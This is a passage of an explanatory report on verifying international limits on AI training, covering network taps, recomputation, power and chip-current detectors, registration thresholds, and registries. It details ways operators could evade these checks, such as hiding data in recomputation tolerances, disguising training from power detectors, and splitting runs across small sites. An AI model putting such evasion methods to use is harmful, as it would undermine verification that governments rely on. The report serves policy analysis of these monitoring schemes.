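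The claim is more accurate for large mixture-of-experts models, which have to synchronize all their parameters but use only a fraction of them for each token. For a 1.7-trillion-parameter model that uses one parameter in 15 per token, the same calculation with many pods gives a 14-fold slowdown. Capping text-only pods at 6 MB per second would increase the slowdown to about 300-fold, and even the 70-billion-parameter run would take about 18 times as long.

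Memory limits are thus best suited to an agreement that restricts the size of new models. An agreement that restricts total computation, the kind that Scher and Thiergart examine, would also have to cover long training runs on smaller models. Lucid Computing leaves these runs to a second phase, in which a verifier would record each pod's traffic and recompute some of its work.

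## Recording traffic at the boundary of declared sites

A verifier can record everything that enters or leaves a declared site instead of limiting traffic. It can then require the operator to show which declared workload produced the data, even when there is little of it.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into three problems: checking that declared work ran as claimed and follows the rules, checking that known data centers did nothing else, and checking that there are no hidden data centers. Recording at the boundary helps with the first two. Network taps are one of six largely independent forms of evidence they propose, alongside security features in chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They expect that operators could get around the technical forms until researchers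 solve several open problems, including how to tell from a cluster's traffic that it ran only the claimed workload.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues have since designed such a system for the boundary of a data center that serves language models (*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026). *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, also by Cankaya, estimates what taps would cost at the boundary and deeper inside the data center.

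### From tap to recomputation

The process has five steps:

1. The operator declares what the site runs, including the models, code and settings.
2. The verifier has a tap installed on every link between the site and the outside world.
3. The tap computes a hash of each batch of passing data and sends only the hash to the verifier. A hash is a short fingerprint, here 32 bytes long, that changes if any bit of the data changes and cannot be turned back into the data. The operator stores the data itself. The hash commits the operator to that data, because any later alteration would no longer match.
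4. The verifier later picks some hashes at random. For each one, the operator delivers the original data, and the inputs that led to it, to a sealed-off evaluation cluster.
5. The cluster checks the data against the hash, runs the declared workload again on the same inputs and compares the results. It tells the verifier only what the two sides have agreed to disclose.

Random checks work well against widespread cheating. If a fraction p of the records is false, k challenges find at least one false record with probability

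1 − (1 − p)^k.

With 3,200 challenges, the verifier has a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who misreports only 0.1 percent of records, no matter how much data the site sends. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that this suits agreements between rival states, because a state that wants to cheat and stay in the agreement has to escape detection every time.

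The two sides also have to protect themselves from each other. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, an optical splitter gives the operator a copy of every hash sent to the verifier, so the operator can recompute it and confirm that the tap leaks nothing else. The device on the link also overwrites optional fields in the packet headers and releases packets on a fixed schedule, which removes ways to hide a message. Both sides contribute to the random numbers the device uses, so neither controls them. Each hash has to cover enough text, because if it covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and identify the one that matched.

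### What full recording costs

Cankaya starts from a unit of 256 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips that generates 385,000 tokens per second. Chat services often send each token in its own package of about 250 bytes, so the unit sends 0.77 Gbps. A data center with 200,000 chips would send about 600 Gbps. To be safe, Cankaya allows for 100 times as much traffic, or 60 Tbps, and estimates that the processors and optical parts would cost $885,000, about 0.01 percent of the $9.3 billion that xAI's Colossus 1 data center cost.

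Storing the data costs more than tapping it. Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 chips that together send 40 GB per second, or 1,260 petabytes a year. Disk drives for that would cost about €22.5 million, under 1 percent of the price of such a site. This excludes servers, electricity and spare copies. But most of the volume is overhead added to the text. At the 17 bits per token that Scher and Thiergart allow, the same text would take up about a hundredth of the space.

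Recording everything inside a data center is impractical because the links that connect one 256-chip unit to others can carry 205 terabits per second. Cankaya suggests fitting optical splitters to all of these links and using a switch to select one at a time at random. Sampling 0.01 percent of the traffic this way would cost about $25,000 per unit, or 0.2 percent of the unit's price, and taps at lower levels of the network could cost up to 1.5 percent. However, many of the fastest connections run over copper, which can't be tapped with a simple splitter. Google's pods, which can hold more than 9,000 chips, are also hard to tap. An operator could complete a frontier run inside one pod, and taps on the links between pods would not record it.

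### Less traffic is cheaper to record

Low-communication training makes traffic volume weaker evidence of a training run, but it also makes a full record of the traffic cheaper to store. The table shows the cost of storing what one of the running example's eight sites sends over 100 days, at Cankaya and colleagues' drive price of €500 for 28 terabytes. Each operator needs to store only what its own sites send, because the data a site receives from the other seven is already in their records.

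| Method | Average rate sent | Data sent in 100 days | Cost of drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 196 Gbps | 212,000 TB | €3.8 million |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 2.0 Gbps | 2,200 TB | €39,000 |
| DiLoCo, H = 100 | 1.96 Gbps | 2,100 TB | €38,000 |
| DisTrO, as reported | 0.91 Gbps | 985 TB | €18,000 |
| Streaming DiLoCo | 0.49 Gbps | 530 TB | €9,500 |
| SparseLoCo | 51 Mbps | 55 TB | €1,000 |

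Recording the real runs would have cost even less. In INTELLECT-1, a machine sent at most 18.6 GB in each of about 930 exchanges, so a single drive could hold everything one machine sent in six weeks. In the Covenant-72B run, about 24 participants each uploaded 2 GB in each of 6,190 rounds, or 300 TB in total. Eleven drives could hold that for about €5,500, a tiny fraction of the cost of renting the machines.

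Synchronous training between buildings requires the most recording capacity. Suppose a building holds 50,000 chips with 400 Gbps connections, and its outside links can carry an eighth of what the chips can send, the lower of Meta's figures. That is 2,500 terabits per second, about 40 times what Cankaya budgeted for a much larger site. A verifier could treat the connected buildings as one site and record only the traffic that leaves the group. Traffic as heavy as that between the buildings is also easy to recognize from its volume alone. Full recording is most practical when traffic is light, which is also when volume is the weakest evidence.

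Traffic from hidden training would still be a small part of a busy site's records. If a site with 100,000 chips sends 320 Gbps of ordinary answers, Streaming DiLoCo's 0.49 Gbps would add 0.15 percent. A batch of 3,200 random challenges would have a 99 percent chance of including some of that traffic. SparseLoCo's 51 Mbps would add only 0.016 percent, and the same batch would have a 40 percent chance. But a training run lasts for weeks, and with 3,200 challenges a day, the chance of catching the SparseLoCo run would reach 97 percent within a week. The verifier could also start with the largest transfers, since few legitimate users receive a 2 GB answer.

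### Checking a declared training run

An agreement may allow some training between sites if the operator declares it. Cankaya and colleagues designed their system for inference, but a verifier could in principle check exchanges between replicas in the same way. With low-communication methods, these exchanges take little storage to record but a lot of computation to check.

To check one site's contribution, the verifier has to repeat one training step with data parallelism, or 100 steps with DiLoCo at H = 100. Over 100 days, the eight sites in the running example would make 6.9 million contributions with data parallelism but only 69,000 with DiLoCo. Making 3,200 challenges would therefore mean repeating 0.05 percent of the run's computation with data parallelism and almost 5 percent with DiLoCo. A less demanding verifier could make 300 challenges to the DiLoCo run, which would repeat 0.4 percent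 of the computation and have a 95 percent chance of exposing an operator who falsified 1 percent of contributions.

The verifier would also need information that never crosses the boundary. It could reconstruct the shared weights at the start of any round from the recorded exchanges, because every site applies the same outer update. But AdamW's statistics and the remainders from error feedback stay inside each site, so the operator would have to commit to them separately. For Decoupled DiLoCo, the evaluation cluster would also need the log of which replicas contributed to each update.

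### What recording needs, and where it fails

A single unrecorded link defeats the system, so the verifier needs more than taps. Cankaya's system overview calls for continuous monitoring of the outer perimeter, the tap cables, everyone who enters, and any radio or sound signals from the servers. Inspectors would also examine randomly chosen equipment. These measures cover only declared sites, because an operator won't install taps at a site it hasn't declared.

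The operator must also be able to provide the original data. Ordinary encryption doesn't prevent this, because the operator can store the keys and give them to the evaluation cluster later. But some newer chips generate keys that even their owner cannot read. Cankaya notes that most frontier AI computing does not yet encrypt traffic between chips this way, though Nvidia is moving toward it.

The largest weakness is that recomputed answers don't always match the originals exactly. Chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round differently, so the verifier has to tolerate small deviations. An operator could use that tolerance to send out hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips serving users at full speed could send up to 40 Mbps this way, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days.

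For low-communication training, 40 Mbps is a lot, since a Covenant-72B participant sent 12.5 Mbps on average. The 40 Mbps estimate assumes that every chip is serving users, which would leave none for training, but if only half were, it would still be 20 Mbps. The paper gives no upper bound on the hidden data that could flow into the site, because users' prompts can contain anything.

Developers can narrow this gap by making inference exactly repeatable. This already works on identical hardware with identical settings, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that does it for a large production model. Cankaya guesses that around 100 bits per second would remain if an agreement also restricted the other free choices in outgoing data. At that rate, sending one Covenant-72B update would take five years. Cankaya calls the remaining rate the most important unknown in judging whether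 taps at the boundary are enough on their own.

A mismatch also does not prove cheating, since faulty hardware and software errors can cause one. In the system overview, Cankaya therefore proposes that both sides agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a clear finding. No one has yet tested the whole system. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of it in software at 39 Mbps, and they expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

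### Power, current and chip readings

Taps at the boundary cannot detect a training run contained in one site until its results leave. Several 2026 studies examined instruments inside the site, which do not depend on any exchange with other sites.

Total power draw alone reveals little about what a site is doing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, as much as many other industrial users. Changes in power over time are more informative, because chips draw more power while they compute than while they exchange gradients. The total therefore rises and falls with every training step.

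Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a data center's power supply. The length of a training step drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so they used a method from sonar that can follow a slowly changing tone. With two readings per second, this method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The most effective of eight disguises hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, the meter would still detect at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, disguised runs needed roughly two to four times as much computation to reach the same loss.

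All the power data came from a statistical model, and the main training run accounted for 90 percent of the computing load. Training could be harder to detect at a real site with more varied work. Other machines that work in a regular cycle would also trigger false detections.

A power meter is much worse at showing how much computation took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured an A100 chip and found that the energy per operation varied about twofold with the numbers involved, even within one 16-bit format. In the worst case, the declared work fills 42 percent of the chip's capacity, and the power reading does not limit how much hidden work could run in the other 58 percent. In a faster 8-bit format, that hidden work could perform 1.16 times as many operations as the whole chip could in the 16-bit format.

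The limit falls to 5.9 percent of capacity under the strictest conditions considered, which include letting the verifier rerun the declared work. A power meter and recomputation therefore work much better together. But if the same percentage applied to a site with 100,000 H100s, the hidden share could do as much computation in about a day as the entire Covenant-72B run.

A probe on a single chip's power cable gives a much clearer signal. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. From five seconds of data, their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models new to it. Training stands out because power dips briefly when the optimizer updates the weights. Disguising the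 training slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. The software detected training under the hardest disguise 48 to 88 percent of the time, or at least 98 percent with an added rule that checks for the dip.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* describes software that learns what declared work looks like and flags anything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. On one H200 and a small model, it detected all 188 hidden training episodes, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate per chip, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. The method also depends on a reference recording that contains only declared work. If the recording includes hidden training, the software can miss such training later and give no sign that anything is wrong.

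Readings from the chips themselves can also help identify training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine standard readings, including power, temperature and memory use, once per second from nine Nvidia chip models. Their software used these readings to distinguish training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. They then spent five rounds devising ways to disguise training and improving the software to detect them. The software recognized at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread over several chips. On single chips, it recognized only 43 to 87 percent of the hardest new disguises, which they had designed with full knowledge of how the software worked.

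These readings need no extra instruments, but they pass through software that the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if the chip's hardware protects the readings from tampering. An outside probe avoids that problem, but each chip needs its own probe, which must be installed and guarded.

### Would these signals survive low-communication training?

None of these studies reports a test of low-communication training between sites. The hardware experiments used a single chip or a machine with up to eight chips, and the power simulations included a gradient exchange in every step.

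The signals from individual chips should remain, because the chips still update the weights at every step with both DiLoCo and DeMo. Training still takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, which Rahman and Tajdari consider the hardest feature to disguise.

The power rhythm of a whole site is less certain. If a replica fits in one machine, its chips exchange gradients so quickly that power may hardly dip. Large models can have a rhythm too slow for the simulated detector, which looked for between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. The running example's ten-second steps produce only 0.1, so a verifier would have to search for slower rhythms, which takes longer recordings. Plain DiLoCo, however, adds a rhythm of its own through its pauses. INTELLECT-1's pauses lasted about eight minutes when the machines were on three continents, and even a slow power meter should show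 pauses that long. Streaming DiLoCo and Decoupled DiLoCo remove most of these pauses.

Reinforcement learning is harder to detect with any of these instruments. A training detector would have correctly classified the work of INTELLECT-2's samplers as inference. Taps at the boundary would provide better evidence, because they would record the repeated downloads of new weights, which the operator would have to explain.

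## Small undeclared sites on ordinary internet connections

At an undeclared site, a verifier has no taps, power meters or bandwidth caps. At best, the verifier has records from internet providers, which show how much data each connection carries, when, and to which addresses.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) consider data centers with 100,000 AI chips easy to find from their size and power use, and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Low-communication training matters most for the smallest sites, because it lets many of them work on one model.

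### Which clusters would have to register

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. Their draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B would have needed approval but would not have been banned.

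Under the draft, any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (16 H100-equivalents) must be in a declared facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines add up to more than 25 Gbps, or if they are networked to work on a task together.

The number 16 follows from the limits on training. At half their peak speed in an 8-bit format, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. They also cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would break the rule by accident. By comparison, Executive Order 14110, which the US government revoked in 2025, required reports only on clusters about 6,300 times as powerful as 16 H100s.

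MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the drafters chose 25 Gbps because it is slower than the links between AI machines in a data center but faster than almost any internet connection elsewhere. They assumed that ordinary connections were too slow for training large models.

The running example shows the problem with that assumption. The table gives the average rate at which each of the eight sites sends data, and the total for all eight because the rule adds up the links. For SparseLoCo, it gives the rate at which they receive data, which is higher.

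| Method | Each site | All eight sites |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 196 Gbps | 1,568 Gbps |
| DeMo, k = 8 | 8.9 Gbps | 71 Gbps |
| DiLoCo, H = 100 | 1.96 Gbps | 15.7 Gbps |
| DisTrO, as reported | 0.91 Gbps | 7.3 Gbps |
| Streaming DiLoCo | 0.49 Gbps | 3.9 Gbps |
| SparseLoCo | 0.36 Gbps | 2.9 Gbps |

Every method except data parallelism stays below 25 Gbps at each site, and of these only DeMo exceeds 25 Gbps in total across all sites. With more sites, the other methods' totals would eventually exceed it too, but a verifier can only add up the links after finding out which sites belong together.

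The running example would still break the rule, because its sites are too big. Even if all eight sites together processed only four million tokens per step, each would need about 53 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed. The bandwidth test matters for sites with 16 H100-equivalents or fewer. These smaller sites take longer to finish each step, so they need even less bandwidth.

Small sites that train one model together also break the rule, whatever their bandwidth, because they are networked to work on a shared task. But as MIRI points out, a ban may not be enforceable. An inspector who came across one of these sites would find a legal number of chips, and its operator could deny that the site was part of anything larger.

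Rahman (2026) simulated such runs in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and concluded that a well-funded operator could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training computation while keeping each site below every proposed registration limit, though this would cost more than training in one data center.

### The 2026 memory limit

Rahman, who also works at MIRI, proposed an amendment that the institute has since adopted. A cluster now has to register if it has more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more than their combined 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips.

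Each site in a DiLoCo run normally holds a whole replica of the model, so the site's memory limits the model's size. Chips of the same speed can have different amounts of memory, so a limit on speed alone lets some small sites hold much larger models than others. The memory limit forces an operator to train a smaller model or split each replica between sites. Training a small model on a huge amount of text uses computation inefficiently, and sites that share a replica have to send each other intermediate results over slow connections.

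Neither problem makes evasion impossible. In an April 2026 post, MIRI estimated that the amendment would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites. Rahman's paper, a month later, kept the fivefold figure but put the extra cost at about 50 percent for a run of 10²⁵ operations. In both accounts, the amendment's main benefit is that investigators would have more sites to find.

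Registration may burden honest owners more than Rahman suggests. The paper says that standard eight-chip machines fall well below the limit, which is true of H100 machines, with 640 GB of memory. But by the paper's figures for Nvidia's next generation, eight chips have about 1,536 GB and the speed of 18 H100s. The owner of even one machine like those in the Covenant-72B run would therefore have to register it, because it would exceed the limits on both memory and speed. This would help a verifier, but the rule would also cover many ordinary businesses and university laboratories.

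### Why monitoring by internet providers rates so low

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work if governments adopted them:

| Measure | Against private operators | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
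| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

Traffic monitoring gets the lowest rating for several reasons. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so providers can study only its volume, timing and destination. The volume can be lower than what an average household connection can carry. Operators can also change the timing without slowing the training much, and an observer who suspects one site may not be able to trace the others. Rahman adds that more research is needed to establish whether any detection method could work.

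Comparing a training site's speed with that of a household connection is a little misleading, because it ignores how much data each transfers over time. In April 2026 the average US connection could download at 310 Mbps and upload at 57 Mbps. An INTELLECT-1 site in the global run averaged 54 Mbps in each direction, which would just have fit on such a connection. But the site ran day and night, uploading about 17 terabytes per month. A Covenant-72B participant uploaded about 4 terabytes per month and downloaded 77. Few households transfer this much data, and a provider could easily list the connections that do.

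Such a list would mostly contain businesses that back up their data, host websites or send video. It would also miss many sites that work on stages of training other than pre-training, which needs the most communication and is the only stage Rahman studied. For example, an INTELLECT-2 sampler that received only the changed weights would have averaged 3 to 4 Mbps, too little for any volume limit to distinguish it from ordinary traffic.

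Capping everyone's internet speed would hinder training more, but Rahman considers it politically unacceptable and infeasible in practice. A site with chips worth hundreds of thousands of dollars can easily afford a better connection, and there are too many customers to audit.

### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate detector could produce mostly false alarms, because almost all internet connections have nothing to do with large training runs. Software that searches network traffic for intruders has the same problem. In 2000 Stefan Axelsson showed that such software needs a very low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that the problem persists.

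Suppose a verifier checks N connections, of which n belong to secret training sites. The detector flags a share d of the training sites and a share f of the innocent connections. The share of flags that are correct is then

d·n / (d·n + f·(N − n)).

The numbers in this table are illustrative. The first three rows assume a country with 100 million connections, 1,000 of which belong to training sites. The last row assumes that other evidence has produced a shortlist of 10,000 connections, including 500 of the 1,000 training sites. In every row, the detector finds 99 percent of the training sites it checks.

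| Connections checked | False-alarm rate | Training sites flagged | Innocent connections flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1% | 990 | 999,990 | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 0.1% | 990 | 99,999 | 1% |
| 100 million | 0.001% | 990 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 495 | 95 | 84% |

With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, about 1,000 innocent connections are flagged for every training site, too many for investigators to follow up. Scher and colleagues' draft allows at most 20 international inspections per country per year, and at that rate checking the roughly 100,000 flags in the second row would take 5,000 years. Domestic police could check more, but they would still spend nearly all their time on innocent customers.

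Watching for longer helps less than it would if false alarms were random, in which case a second check would clear most innocent connections. A company that copies its files to another city every night will look the same next week, so a second check would flag it again.

The example also makes a generous assumption about the detector's accuracy. No study cited here has tested a detector on low-communication training over the internet. The nearest comparison is the simulated power meter of Kimpson and colleagues, which had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent with a full day of monitoring. That rate would produce about one false alarm across 1,000 declared data centers and 100,000 across 100 million connections.

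Traffic records could still be useful once a tip, a purchase record or an inspection has narrowed the search to a few suspects, as with the shortlist in the last row. A verifier can then check whether the suspects exchange data with one another and when, which would help to confirm a suspicion and perhaps to find related sites.

### Cloud providers can see more

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are more optimistic, but they consider an easier setting, in which operators rent chips from cloud companies. "Compute structuring" means dividing a training run into parts that each stay below a reporting limit, as money launderers divide large payments. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten companies can host a frontier run, and that these companies know their customers and report large jobs to each other or to a regulator.

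Seferis and Fist propose a method with two stages. The first marks a job as possible training if its total computation, its speed or the bandwidth between its machines exceeds a limit. The second looks for marked jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, adds up their computation, and sends the group for inspection if the sum is too large. Seferis and Fist argue that even a thousandfold cut in communication leaves enough data to detect, partly because an ordinary training job should exchange hardly any data with the outside world. They accept many false alarms because there are few companies to check.

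The method fails if the jobs exchange almost no data. How little they must exchange to escape detection depends on the safety margin. Over 100 days, each site in the running example sends 212,000 terabytes with data parallelism and 55 terabytes with SparseLoCo. A limit set at one-thousandth of the data-parallel volume (212 terabytes) would miss SparseLoCo, but a limit set at one ten-thousandth (about 21 terabytes) would catch it.

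None of this applies to undeclared sites, because an internet provider does not know whether a customer has any AI chips. A cloud company already knows that a job uses AI chips and how much computation it performs, so it only needs the traffic to work out which jobs belong together.

### Registries and location checks

Rahman prefers measures for finding chips and people instead of data flows. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, each country would have 120 days to gather its covered clusters into declared facilities and submit a register listing the type, location and connections of every chip in them. The country would update the register at least every 90 days and announce transfers two weeks ahead. Monitors at chip factories would record new chips from the start.

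Rahman considers this especially effective against distributed training, which wastes some of its computation and therefore needs more chips than training in one place. But the register has to be nearly complete. A register that missed 0.1 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 would have missed about 15,700 H100-equivalents, nearly as many chips as Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model. Under the draft, small groups of chips also stay outside the register, and countries need only make reasonable efforts to track their sale.

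Location checks would make it harder to move registered chips in secret. A trusted server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge that only that chip can answer and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be at most 150 kilometers away for each millisecond the reply takes. Ansari considers software versions feasible in the near term and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

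At that precision, the check can show that a chip has left a region, but not which building it is in. Rahman expects that authorities could use reported locations to find secret sites, but that seems too optimistic if they have only delay measurements. A large number of chips that stopped responding would be a clearer warning. Many older chips can't take part in the check, and they will remain useful for training for years.

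A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism that shows whether smugglers have diverted them. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but a cosponsor says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). In November 2026 the bill was under consideration for the annual defense act. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) points out that the House committee's version treats location signals and periodic audits as alternatives. The bill covers only chips in foreign countries, so it would not reveal secret sites within the United States.

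### Whistleblowers and inspections

A run at many sites needs people to buy, install and repair the machines, and any of them might report it. Suppose each of these insiders has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is then 18 percent with 20 insiders and 87 percent with 200. A verifier can raise these chances by offering money and protection. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties, and Scher and colleagues' draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum.

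The argument is weaker for smaller runs. MIRI's post describes an operation with tens of thousands of sites, but a run just above the draft's ban threshold would need far fewer. The argument is also weaker when a government runs the operation, because it can choose loyal staff and punish disclosure.

Challenge inspections, made at short notice at a suspected site, have a precedent in nuclear arms control. Rahman notes that the United States and Russia could each carry out 18 inspections a year under their last treaty. At an undeclared training site, inspectors could find equipment and records that lead them to the other sites in the same training run. They would need to visit several sites at once, because a method like Decoupled DiLoCo lets training continue when one site drops out.

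The draft gives a country 24 hours to admit inspectors, but its Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, must approve every inspection by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, where the other would most want one. The draft relies on each country's intelligence services to compensate.

### How far the evidence for evasion goes

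Rahman's case for these measures depends on a simulator, and Rahman acknowledges its limits. Its main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas, but the conclusions extend them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many replicas. The simulator also assumes that the operator has unlimited fresh training text and up to two years to finish, and that all sites complete their work at the same time. Rahman thinks the general finding is robust but the precise figures are uncertain, especially above 10²⁶ operations.

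Rahman's simulator assumes, based on Covenant-72B, that compressing updates 150-fold wastes only 1 percent of the computation. This looks too favorable to the operator, because small experiments by Sarfi and colleagues suggest that the waste could be much larger. However, newer inner optimizers may reduce the penalty for using many replicas, which is the largest source of waste in most of the simulated runs.

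The ratings of the countermeasures are expert judgments, not measurements. The low rating for traffic monitoring is the best supported, because real training runs have needed to send only small volumes of data. Nobody has tested how complete a registry could become or how many insiders would come forward.

### How much visibility is disappearing?

Kryś and colleagues agree with Ansari that low-communication training makes runs harder to detect, but they draw different conclusions. They separate "distributed" training, in which one organization uses several sites, from "decentralised" training, in which a community contributes computers and nobody is fully in control. They expect distributed training to help the largest companies grow beyond the power supply of a single site. Decentralised training could spread capabilities more widely and leave governments with no single place to shut a model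 down.

They think controls on chips will keep their value. Low-communication methods change where the chips can be, but training still needs as many of them. Large companies can also adopt any improvement that comes from small networks. Export controls would still restrict who can train the most capable models, even if a verifier could no longer detect each run.

In an April 2026 taxonomy of hardware governance, Ansari calls the assumption of centralized training "increasingly fragile" and warns that the physical detectability of frontier runs could erode within a decade if distributed training keeps growing. Much of the evidence for this comes from Kryś and colleagues' paper, so they and Ansari disagree mostly about emphasis. Ansari focuses on what happens to methods that depend on seeing large clusters, while Kryś and colleagues focus on who will have enough chips.

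How much visibility has been lost so far depends on the compute threshold an agreement sets. Covenant-72B was trained over the internet and already used about half of the 10²⁴ operations at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. It used about 1/20 of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and 1/200 of California's 10²⁶. Frontier runs are even larger, and the ones developers have publicly described still take place in data centers too big to hide.
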